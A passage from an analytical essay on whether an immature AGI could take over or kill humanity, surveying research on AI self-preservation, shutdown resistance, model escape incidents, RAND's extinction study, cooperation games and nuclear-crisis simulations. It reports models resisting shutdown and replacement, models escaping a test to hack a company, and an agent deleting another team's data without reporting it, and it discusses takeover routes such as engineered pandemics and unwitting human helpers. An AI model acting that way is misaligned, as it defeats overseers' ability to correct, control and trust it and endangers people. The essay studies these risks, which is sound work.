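There is some evidence that models respond to the prospect of replacement. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence in fictional tests where it was about to be taken offline, especially if its replacement did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical methods, but it engaged in "concerning misaligned behaviors" when the test left it no ethical option. The tests were designed to restrict the model's choices, so they show that a motive to avoid replacement can arise but not how often it would.

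Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Olle Häggström is skeptical of using this policy to prevent resistance. The policy might reassure an AGI that only wanted to go on existing, but it would do little for one that wanted to change the world, unless that AGI expected somebody to run it again.

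### Rivalry

An AI willing to pause for a month to save people might be afraid to do so while other AIs kept growing. Suppose two AIs have industries of equal size that double every month. If one of them pauses for a month, its industry ends up half the size of the other's.

If both AIs paused together, they could spare people without either falling behind the other. They would have to trust each other, or be able to check that neither was cheating. An industrial race among AIs that can't coordinate could kill everyone even if none of them wanted anyone dead, and it is one of Greenblatt's exceptions to the argument from slight concern.

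Greenblatt also thinks mass death becomes more likely as the number of rogue AIs grows, because at least one might be in a position to benefit from a pandemic. The reader who had argued for the engineered virus disagreed and thought the number mattered less than the power of the leading AI, since any hostile AI still weak enough to fear people would have a reason to kill them, whether or not it had rivals.

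Rival AIs might instead protect people. A reader of Carlsmith's framework argued that an AI attempting a violent takeover would have to fight everyone whose plans it threatened, including other AIs. Future wars might therefore be fought between two coalitions, each including both humans and AIs. Carlsmith adds that an AI that needs allies with different values can expect a smaller share of whatever they win. An AI with human allies would have a reason not to release a disease that could kill them.

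In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano argued that AI systems might eventually coordinate to disempower humanity, with many systems failing at the same time. But AIs that could coordinate that well could also agree to slow down together, if they cared enough about people. A race between AIs is likely to kill humanity only if the AIs are bad at cooperating with each other as well as with humans.

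### Whether immaturity would spoil the attack

An AGI that rushes, misjudges its chances and can't work with others seems likely to bungle an attempt to kill everyone. Barkan and colleagues think AI systems' poor knowledge of their own abilities currently limits several kinds of misalignment risk, partly because a failed action can lead to detection. They warn that this could change quickly.

A weak AGI might also have only a few routes to takeover, such as hacking data centers or lying to people, and Carlsmith thinks fairly crude training against deception or harm might be enough to block those. It would gain less from takeover, too. Control of the world may be worth having if someone hands it over, but not if the only way to take it is to destroy the world with nuclear weapons. An AGI that understood this would often decide against attacking, though one that misjudged the consequences might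 still attack.

The best answer to these objections is that the AGI's abilities could be uneven. It might be very good at designing viruses but very bad at predicting how it would keep its servers running afterwards. Yrimon's readers disagreed about how intelligent it would need to be. One guessed that an IQ of about 200 might be enough to design a suitable virus. Another thought even that was unnecessary, because humanity already has nuclear weapons and an AGI might trick someone into using them. The same reader expected an AGI to spare humanity as a whole until it had robots that could maintain its infrastructure, but an AGI with poor foresight might not take that precaution.

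The four mechanisms differ in how much they would reduce the attack's chance of success. Impatience rules out slow preparation, and overconfidence leads an AGI to attack when it is likely to lose. The threat of replacement and the pressure of a race change what an AGI would gain by waiting, but they don't make it less skillful. An AGI that planned well, was unwilling to cooperate and expected its developer to replace it next month would be more dangerous than a reckless one, though it would still have to do a month's work without making a serious mistake.

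### Whether failed attempts would warn people in time

A reckless AGI would probably fail before it succeeded, and people might learn from the failure. Yrimon imagines one version of GPT trying to persuade all its users to lobby politicians against releasing the next one. That would be a "fire alarm", because it would show that an existing AGI feared its successor.

*Preparing for a warning shot* gives several reasons to expect such failures. Developers often retrain and replace their models, so a model that expected this might make a clumsy attempt while it could. Its abilities would also be uneven, so it might overestimate itself or overlook an important obstacle. A commenter on *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* expected AI employees to embezzle money, AI assistants to threaten their users and AI soldiers to desert. The commenter thought events like these would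 convince most people that there was a serious problem.

The value of a warning depends on how quickly people respond. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and that people prevent further attempts after three failures. The chance that one of the first three attempts succeeds is about 27 percent. If people act after a single failure, the risk is 10 percent, and if they need ten failures, it is about 65 percent. If early attempts are so clumsy that each has only a 1 percent chance of success, the risk over three attempts falls to about 3 percent.

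MIRI doubts that people would respond well to early AI incidents. In *Will there be warning shots?*, it argues that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, so these incidents may look too minor to justify drastic action. People might draw the wrong lesson even from a serious disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that they needed to build a better AI for pandemic defense as quickly as possible.

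When an AI misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. MIRI contrasts this with NASA's response to the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to identify the probable causes, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the moon succeeded.

A failed attempt to kill everyone with a disease might not look like an attack. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* proposes several tests an event would have to pass to prompt effective action. Among other things, it would have to happen early enough, make a strong impression, surprise people, and turn them against further AI development. They would also have to believe that AI had caused it. A pandemic would make a strong impression, but its origin might remain uncertain, as COVID-19's has. Governments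 overwhelmed by the disease might have no time to deal with AI, or might decide that they needed more AI to develop treatments.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident partially tests the argument that an immature AGI would strike first. Booth reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) that the immediate harm was limited and that many people called the incident a warning shot. In *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026), Soares said that people should take it as a warning "to not make them [AI models] smarter".

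In September, senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). An advocacy group sued the company, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI". "These are our warning shots," Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, told the senators. "Next time, we may not be so lucky." Liu reported that two senators nevertheless worried that slowing AI development would give China an advantage. A third doubted that a government as controlling as China's would let rogue AI agents operate unchecked.

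People recognized this warning within days, a better response than one would expect from MIRI's argument. Ten weeks later, senators were still debating whether to slow down at all. This pace might be fast enough if the next few attempts are equally harmless, but not if one of them involves a lethal pathogen.

A warning could also lead developers to fix an AGI's judgment but not its aims. After a clumsy attack, they might train the next AGI to judge its chances of success more accurately, because customers want a system that can predict when it will fail. If its aims were still misaligned, it would be less likely to make the kind of mistake that exposed its predecessor.

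## The case that an AGI without foresight could not kill everyone

On one view, the faults that make an immature AGI reckless also make it much less dangerous. If it misjudged its chances and attacked too soon, it might never come close to killing everyone, because it would have to complete a long and difficult campaign while people tried to stop it. If it cared mostly about the near future, it would have little reason to start one.

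### What a takeover requires

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes the kind of system that might be able to take power from people. It has advanced capabilities, meaning that it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It engages in agentic planning, meaning that it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of some objective. It also has strategic awareness, meaning that its model is good enough to show what it could do with more power. Such a system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

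A takeover is hard to imagine if an AI lacks unusual abilities, doesn't plan, or doesn't understand the wider world. People could easily defeat a system with no unusual abilities. A chatbot that writes an excellent business plan on request is a planner in Carlsmith's sense only if it uses the plan to pursue a goal. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, does plan, but it models only the game, so it can't plan to stop anyone from switching it off.

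Carlsmith focuses on systems that seek power because he thinks people could contain most other faults. He imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends power to only one of two towns. This could do serious harm, but the AI does not try to stop engineers from fixing it. Such an AI can do only as much damage as its existing position allows, and Carlsmith finds it hard to see why people would fail to correct it before it threatened everyone.

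Carlsmith's three conditions exclude an AGI that doesn't understand what power is good for, because it would lack strategic awareness, but an impatient AGI could meet all three, because they don't require long-term objectives. Carlsmith does think short-term objectives would reduce the risk, since a system that has them gains less from deceptions that take a long time to work and is more likely to give up power once it has finished using it. But he warns that an extremely capable system could do a lot of harm even in a short time, and he doubts that developers could easily make sure a system's objectives were short-term.

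### Limits on what people let an AI do

An AGI's power also depends on what it has access to. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this point in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect organizations to adopt AI slowly, especially where mistakes could kill people. Similarly, factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganize the work.

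Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI would have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or robbed the store, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. An AGI with poor foresight would probably make many mistakes like this, so people would seldom put it in charge of anything vital. They could also restrict its permissions, monitor it and install safeguards that did not depend on its good intentions.

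This is a good reason to doubt that an obviously reckless AGI would ever control a power grid. The argument is weaker for an AGI that does ordinary jobs well and misjudges only rare, unfamiliar situations, because testing might not expose the problem. An AGI might also take access nobody gave it, as the OpenAI models did when they hacked Hugging Face.

### Why extinction is harder than catastrophe

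Even an AGI that got past these limits would have to reach every group of survivors. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the American research organization RAND, examined this problem. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count a disaster that left survivors, even if it destroyed civilization.

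The team examined nuclear war, disease and climate change:

- **Nuclear war.** They concluded that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads.
- **Disease.** They judged an engineered pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but an AI would still have to reach communities that cut themselves off.
- **Climate change.** They thought people could survive an acceleration of ordinary warming, if necessary by moving towards the poles. Deliberate production of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

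According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team called the last of these a "true extinction threat" but found it unclear how AI would help cause it.

Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, an attack would have to spare no more than about one person in 1.6 million.

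According to the study, an AI could not cause extinction unless it adopted extinction as an objective, gained control of the necessary physical systems, got people to help while concealing what it was doing, and kept operating without people to maintain it.

An immature AGI would have particular trouble with several of them. It would have little reason to pursue survivors who no longer threatened it, and a secret project lasting months would require patience and careful planning. Control of physical systems might be easier, since people might already have put the AGI in charge of some.

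The RAND study is good evidence that an AI could cause an enormous catastrophe without causing extinction. It is weaker evidence that extinction is unlikely, because the team examined only three kinds of attack and dismissed only one of them, nuclear war. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a superintelligence might find a method the team hadn't considered.

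The Observatory also thinks an AI could take control first and kill everyone later. Its example is the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered. An AI that forced humanity to surrender could then take as long as it liked to kill everyone. The comparison leaves out the German army, which had already invaded the country. More importantly, an AGI that kept control for decades to exterminate people later would be very patient. The Observatory's argument is therefore a serious objection to RAND's general conclusion, but it offers little support for the view that an impatient AGI could cause extinction.

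### Dependence on human upkeep

Data centers depend on people for electricity, cooling and spare parts. RAND's researchers considered a pandemic in which an AI used drones to spread a disease. They argued that once enough people had died, the infrastructure the AI depended on "would almost certainly shut down".

Workers in cities and power stations would be among the easiest people to infect, and remote communities would be among the hardest. Unless an early AGI had already built robots to replace those workers, the attack would disable its own servers while some of its targets were still alive.

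An early AGI without foresight would probably fail to cause extinction mainly because it would depend on people to keep its machines running. This dependence could save people even if they didn't understand the AGI, outwit it or notice the attack in time. But it would save only those still alive when the machines stopped, and only if the disease didn't spread to them without the machines' help.

### Why an impatient AGI might take a deal

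An AGI that could eventually overcome these obstacles might still decide that a long campaign wasn't worth it. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* observes that an impatient AI would care less about a takeover, especially if much of the prize lost its value before the takeover was complete. It would also be more likely to accept a deal with humans.

Suppose takeover would be worth 100 points to an AGI, would take three years, and has a 50 percent chance of success. If failure is worth nothing and the AGI gets nothing along the way, the attempt is worth

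0.5 × δ³ × 100.

With a δ of 0.95 a year, that is about 43 points. With a δ of 0.5, it is only about 6, so a much smaller immediate reward could persuade the AGI not to attempt a takeover. In return, the AGI would have to give up its means of attack, for example by handing over stolen passwords or letting its developers inspect it. Otherwise it could take the reward and still attempt the takeover.

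An uncooperative AGI might refuse even a deal that would benefit it. Impatience also matters less if takeover is quick, and an AGI that expects to be replaced can have a reason to strike early.

Some mathematical work supports the idea that patience encourages power-seeking. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses research by Alexander Turner and colleagues on agents that always choose the best course for a given reward. In many of their models, an agent that is shut down can never leave that state. They showed that for most possible rewards, the agent does better by keeping its options open. They conjectured that patient agents, those with a discount factor close to 1, would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

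An impatient agent has less reason to keep options that would benefit it only later. Even a patient agent might avoid shutdown without harming many people, for instance by copying itself to another computer. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* points out that an agent's motive to avoid shutdown is a reason to expect catastrophe only if the agent thinks it must disempower humanity to keep running.

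### Agents that don't care how long they run

If the desire to keep running makes an AGI dangerous, developers could try to build one without that desire. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed doing this by training agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown.

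Such an agent might prefer a ten-day life in which it makes more paperclips to one in which it makes fewer. But it has no preference between any ten-day life and any twenty-day life, however many paperclips it would make in each. Thornley defines preference by behavior, so an agent that always chooses A over B prefers A, and one that chooses between them at random has no preference.

An example with invented numbers shows why this should keep an agent from resisting shutdown. An agent that wants paperclips can either leave its off-switch alone or block it, using effort that could have made one paperclip.

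| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of early shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 100 | 50% |
| Block the switch | 9 | 99 | 10% |

An ordinary agent blocks the switch because it expects 90 paperclips if it does and 55 if it doesn't. Thornley's agent ignores how blocking the switch affects its chance of early shutdown. Blocking would leave it with one fewer paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late, so it leaves the switch alone.

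An ordinary agent that valued long and short lives equally would have a reason to resist shutdown if the longer life offered even one extra paperclip. Thornley wants agents that lack a preference between long and short lives however much either is improved. He compares this to having no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, which may remain true even after chocolate chips improve the mint. A big enough improvement would give a person a preference, but no improvement would give Thornley's agents a preference between lives of different lengths.

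One worry is that somebody could exploit an agent with gaps in its preferences by offering it a series of trades that left it worse off. The agent might then fill in the gaps to protect itself, and start to care when it was shut down. Thornley replies that it could protect itself just as well by making a plan and sticking to it. That is a reasonable answer for an agent that can stick to plans, but an immature AGI might not be good at sticking to them.

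Developers train such an agent by giving it less reward when it repeatedly chooses to run for the same length of time. They also prevent it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. Because it can't deliberately alternate between long and short runs, it learns to choose at random. It still gets more reward for doing its job well within whatever time it has.

Thornley and his colleagues tried this on simple agents that collected coins in small grid worlds and could delay their own shutdown. The agents learned to collect coins effectively while choosing at random how long to run. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports further grid-world tests by Cullen and colleagues, in which agents came close to the best possible results on both measures. These experiments show that the training method can work, but they provide little evidence about whether the result would hold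 in an AGI that understood its own situation and had many ways to influence what people did.

Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem can greatly reduce an AI's performance, and he doubts that the evidence for the problem is strong enough to justify this loss. In one experiment he discusses, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of math problems and warned them that requesting the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 percent or less in the OpenAI models, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that explaining exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested. None of the models had a chance to cause serious harm, so the experiments can't show what an AGI would do during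 an attack.

Thornley presents his proposal as a third line of defense, in case developers fail to give an AGI the right aims or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. Even if the proposal worked perfectly, an AGI might still kill people for their resources, and someone would have to switch it off in time. The proposal would therefore protect much better against a slow takeover than against a quick attack.

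### Short plans with permanent effects

The simplest reply to the claim that extinction requires foresight is that a contagious disease spreads on its own, so an AGI that planned only a few days ahead could cause deaths for years. Carlsmith accepts that pathogens and other self-replicating threats are more like a power-seeking AI than nuclear contamination is, although they lack the AI's intelligence.

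The reply succeeds only if the short plan includes everything the AGI needs to do. Releasing a weapon might take a minute, but designing and making it could take months. The whole plan would be short only if the AGI could do this preparation very quickly or if people had already done it, perhaps as part of a military program.

The attack would also have to reach isolated communities without a second campaign against them. RAND's researchers suggest that even if enough people survived the attack to rebuild, humanity might die out later, because survivors of a collapse would be far more vulnerable to natural disasters. In that case, an AGI could cause extinction after it had stopped working. But this would depend partly on luck and be much less certain than an attack that killed everyone directly.

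### Destroying what it depends on

An AGI might not realize that it needed people until it had killed them. Thorstad notes that an existential catastrophe would greatly set back many aims, and an AGI that understood this would have a reason to avoid one. An AGI with the same aims but poor foresight could cause the catastrophe anyway.

An AGI could also understand the consequences of killing everyone and not care. Suppose it gets 1 point a week while it lives alongside people. If it kills them, it gets 1.5 points a week until its machines break down, then nothing. Killing them is worth more to the AGI only if it is impatient enough, and how impatient it must be depends on how long the machines last.

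| How long the machines run without people | The AGI attacks if its yearly δ is below |
|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 0.0008 |
| 1 year | 0.33 |
| 3 years | 0.69 |
| 10 years | 0.90 |

If killing everyone would make its machines fail within weeks, an AGI would have to be almost completely indifferent to next year to choose to do it. A mistake is a much more plausible cause of such an attack. An AGI that wrongly expected its machines to run forever would attack at any value of δ, because it would think it was giving up nothing.

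RAND's team concluded that extinction could not happen by accident, but this kind of mistake would not be an accident in their sense, because the AGI would intend to kill everyone and be wrong only about what happened to it afterwards. Anyone arguing that such an AGI could cause extinction would have to explain how it planned such a difficult attack well enough to succeed while overlooking its own need for electricity. They would also have to show that the last survivors would die before the power failed, or that the attack could continue without power.

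### Copies and human helpers

An AGI that loses track of long projects could divide them among many copies of itself. One copy could write a plan, others could carry out short tasks, and others could check the results. The plan would remain in shared files even if no copy remembered it. Carlsmith's definitions allow for this, since a planning system can consist of interacting parts that aren't planners themselves.

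Checking can greatly improve the odds of finishing a long project. Suppose a project has 500 steps, each with a 99 percent chance of success, and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. Without checking, the chance of completing the project is less than 1 percent. If other copies of the AGI catch and correct nine out of ten mistakes, the chance rises to about 61 percent.

This reply assumes that the copies can correct mistakes before they do damage. The copies can rewrite a faulty computer program, but they can't make investigators forget a suspicious order of laboratory equipment. They would also tend to share blind spots. If the original AGI didn't realize that it depended on people, a thousand copies might not realize it either. For the reply to work, the copies would have to keep to one goal, notice each other's mistakes and stay hidden while they did it.

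People could supply some of the foresight an AGI lacked. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI could steal money and hire people to do whatever it couldn't. A skilled manager might keep a project going for years without knowing what it was for. But each helper could expose the plot. If each of 100 helpers had an independent 2 percent chance of becoming suspicious and reporting their work, the chance of at least one report would be about 87 percent.

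An AGI might need only a few helpers, or it might find someone who wanted humanity to die out. That person would supply much of the foresight, and the danger would be closer to a terrorist using AI than to an immature AGI acting alone. The reply is strongest if ordinary people could complete most of the project without understanding it or arousing suspicion.

### Robots in place of people

An AGI will depend less on people as robots take over more physical work. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warned in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that a hostile AI or government might one day take control of millions of robots through a software update. They were most worried about robots that could move easily, handle objects skillfully and run powerful AI on board. They recommended designing robots for specialized jobs where possible, and banning combinations of abilities that were too dangerous.

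Automation could also weaken people's defenses. Vermeer and colleagues point out that if robots had taken over much of the repair work, too few trained people might be left to restore essential services after an attack. Their most serious examples involve attacks on infrastructure and large numbers of deaths, not extinction, so the paper doesn't show that robots would give an AGI the means to kill everyone.

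To live without people indefinitely, an AGI would need machines that could maintain power plants, mine and refine materials, manufacture computer chips and repair each other. But to cause extinction, it would only need machines that outlast the survivors. With enough spare parts and solar panels, they might run for years without new chips. An AGI with poor foresight wouldn't need to plan for these machines either, because companies already want humanoid robots to make up for worker shortages.

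## How cooperative present AI systems are

An AGI that had robots to look after its servers could still leave people alone, but the scenario's second condition is that it would not be disposed to cooperate. Nobody can test such an AGI yet, but it would probably descend from large language models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini. Researchers have had these models play games that economists use to measure cooperation in people.

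### Repeated two-player games

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in the earlier example. Affonso told the models in the prompt that each match would last ten rounds. The two moves had neutral names such as J and F, so that a model couldn't respond to the word "cooperate".

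Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time when they play the game once. The models' averages reflect very different patterns of play.

| Model | Overall cooperation | After the other player cooperated | After the other player cheated | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
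| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

In the last round, when cheating goes unpunished, people cooperate only 10 to 20 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, the last round. A far-sighted AGI would behave this way if it kept its agreements only while somebody could punish it for breaking them.

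GPT-5 Nano looks more like the immature AGI of the scenario. A tit-for-tat opponent cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Against such an opponent, cheating in all ten rounds earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Cooperating throughout earns 3 points a round, or 30, and cooperating for nine rounds before cheating in the tenth earns 32. GPT-5 Nano cheated from the start, which against this opponent gives up more than half the points that a patient and entirely selfish player could earn.

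Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated with a cooperator in the tenth and last round, which a selfish player would not do because it loses 2 points and gains nothing in return. Affonso's explanation is that training made the model value cooperation for its own sake, although the model may just not have worked backward from the end of the game. Affonso's explanation fits better with the model's written reasoning, in which it mentioned fairness and mutual benefit even in that round. This result is the clearest evidence from these games against the second condition.

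The models differed much less in strategic skill than in cooperation. Scores for coordinating with a partner and for reasoning about an opponent's actions varied little between developers. A developer could therefore build a very capable strategist that isn't cooperative, as the scenario requires.

Affonso puts the gap in cooperation at 48-fold, but some of it probably comes from the choice of opponents. The 16 mostly cheaper models played both each other and fixed programs like tit-for-tat, while the nine advanced models played only the fixed programs. A model that answers cheating with cheating will cooperate less when its opponents include GPT-5 Nano, even if it is no less disposed to cooperate. Anthropic's cheaper Haiku models cooperated about 40 percent of the time and its larger models about 70 percent. Affonso reads this as a sign that cooperation grows with capability, but the two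 groups faced different opponents. Among the advanced models, which faced the same opponents, the gap is far smaller: 48.4 percent for GPT-5.4, 56.2 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, and 69 to 71.5 percent for the four Claude models. Each of these models played each opponent only once per game.

The rankings also change from one generation of models to the next. In 2025, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran evolutionary tournaments, in which successful players multiplied and replaced unsuccessful ones. Payne (2026) summarizes the results of nearly 32,000 decisions in *AI Arms and Influence*. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even where this ruined them. Among the newer models in Affonso's study, the two companies had almost swapped places. Cooperation among OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 percent for GPT-4.1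 Mini and 6.3 percent for GPT-5 Mini, while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 percent to 56.8 percent. Neither company is likely to have aimed for these rates, so how cooperative a model is today is weak evidence of how cooperative its successor will be.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports more uniform results from a different method. Four recent models from three developers described complete strategies in words instead of choosing a move each round, and the researchers turned these strategies into programs that played each other. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, the strategies leaned towards cooperation. A model may recommend cooperation when it plans a whole match in advance and still cheat when it faces a single choice.

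Older and smaller models often cooperated when they had no strategic reason to. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) tested five small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. When players knew that they would keep getting new partners, people cooperated 28.5 percent of the time, while several of the models cooperated more than 80 percent of the time. GPT-4 had the opposite fault in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Elif Akata and colleagues, where it never cooperated again after its partner defected once. Neither behavior suggests that the models' choices depended much on the value of future rounds.

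### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

Developers now train most advanced models to reason at length before they answer. Two studies from 2025 suggested that this could make models more selfish.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a public goods game with four players. Each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or gives them to a common pot, which is doubled and split equally among all four. If everyone contributes, each player ends with 200 points. A player who keeps the 100 points while the other three contribute ends with 250. Contributing helps the group but leaves the contributor 50 points worse off, whatever the others do.

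GPT-4o played 100 one-round trials of this game in each setting. It was generous when it answered quickly, but it contributed much less often when it reasoned through the payoffs in steps, and still less as the number of steps grew. It also contributed less when it could reflect on its first answer and decide again.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of models play a public goods game many times and let them choose which rules to play under. Some models built up a high level of cooperation and kept it, some fluctuated, some slowly became less cooperative, and some stuck to a fixed strategy whatever happened. OpenAI's first models trained for long reasoning, the o1 series, cooperated particularly poorly, while some models without such training cooperated well.

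Affonso's results make it doubtful that visible thinking generally changes how much a model cooperates. Two of the models had versions with and without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3 percent of the time in one version and 39.8 percent in the other, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 percent of the time without thinking and 26.5 percent with it. Which company developed a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability.

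The type of game may explain part of the disagreement. Careful reasoning shows that a selfish player should contribute nothing in a game played once, but should cooperate in a ten-round match with an opponent who retaliates, at least until near the end. Reasoning would then make a model better at pursuing the goals it already has, and whether it cooperated would depend on the game. This can't explain why the o1 series did badly in repeated play. Affonso's comparison also can't rule out that training a model to think made it less cooperative, because switching off its thinking doesn't undo that training, which could have affected both versions equally.

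Reminding models of long-term consequences has helped in at least one setting. In the GovSim simulations, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, groups of agents shared a resource, such as a fishery, that collapsed if they took too much. Most models of the time exhausted it, and even the best group sustained it in fewer than 54 percent of runs. The researchers traced many failures to agents that did not work out how their catch would affect later stocks. The agents did significantly better when they considered what would happen if everyone took as much as they did.

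Those agents seem to have lacked foresight more than goodwill. A reminder can lead a system that has overlooked next year's fish to show restraint, but only if the system cares about them. Affonso planned to vary how prompts framed the players' goals but did not do so on a large scale, so it is unclear how much such reminders would change the behavior of newer models.

### Simulated nuclear crises

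Matrix games played for a few points are a poor substitute for a conflict in which one side could destroy the other. Payne got somewhat closer by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On every turn, each side announced what it intended to do, then chose an action without seeing the other side's choice. The action could differ from the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender through protests and conventional war to a full nuclear exchange.

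In 95 percent of the games, at least one model used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. In 76 percent, at least one threatened a strategic nuclear strike. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, including a minimal one, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly. The mildest option any model chose was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 percent of choices.

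Threats seldom produced restraint either. After one side took an action at the nuclear level, its opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by turn four, even though each found the other's threats believable. Under the usual theory of deterrence, believable threats between human governments should make both sides more careful.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than anything else. Payne scored each action on a scale that reached 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's highest action had a median score of 175, which means posturing without using any weapons, and it lost every match against another model. In games with a deadline, the median rose to 900, and it won six of eight matches. Its opponents had learned to predict restraint and did not anticipate the change. Two of its games ended in all-out nuclear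 war, but in both cases the simulation's random accidents had raised an already extreme choice to 1,000, and only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

In the elimination model, an AGI that expects its developer to replace it might attack when it would otherwise have stayed peaceful. GPT-5.2 behaved similarly once waiting meant certain defeat. Testers who had seen only the games without deadlines would have called GPT-5.2 the safest of the three models.

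Claude's conduct is relevant to the commitment problem because its record of keeping small promises gave its opponents very little evidence about whether it would keep large ones. While the stakes were low, its actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. But 70 percent of its actions in the middle of the scale went further than it had announced, as did 60 percent of those at the top.

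But Payne's set-up gave the models many reasons to be aggressive. They played national leaders, some described as tolerant of risk, and the text of one crisis included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Every game produced a winner and a loser. The deadlines also came with particular stories, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. The sample was also small, since each model played only 14 sides across the 21 games.

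*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) describes earlier work in which models made different decisions in simulated crises after researchers reworded the prompt or ran the same one again. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A single simulated war is therefore weak evidence of how a model is generally disposed to act.

Older models also tended to escalate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of simulated countries. All five escalated at first, and most of them occasionally took violent or nuclear action, although peaceful actions were more common. The models in Payne's games were much better strategists but no more likely to back down.

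Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 56.8 percent of the time in Affonso's games, well above the human average. But in Payne's experiment it used tactical nuclear weapons in 79 percent of its games, and only half of its actions matched its announcements. Its play in the prisoner's dilemma would have been a very poor predictor of its conduct in a crisis.

### Keeping rules when cheating pays

Being cooperative also includes following agreed rules when breaking them would be quicker. An agent that accepts a job with stated limits has something like an agreement with the person who assigned it, and those limits often protect other people.

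In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The measure covers 20 models and averages the results of 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

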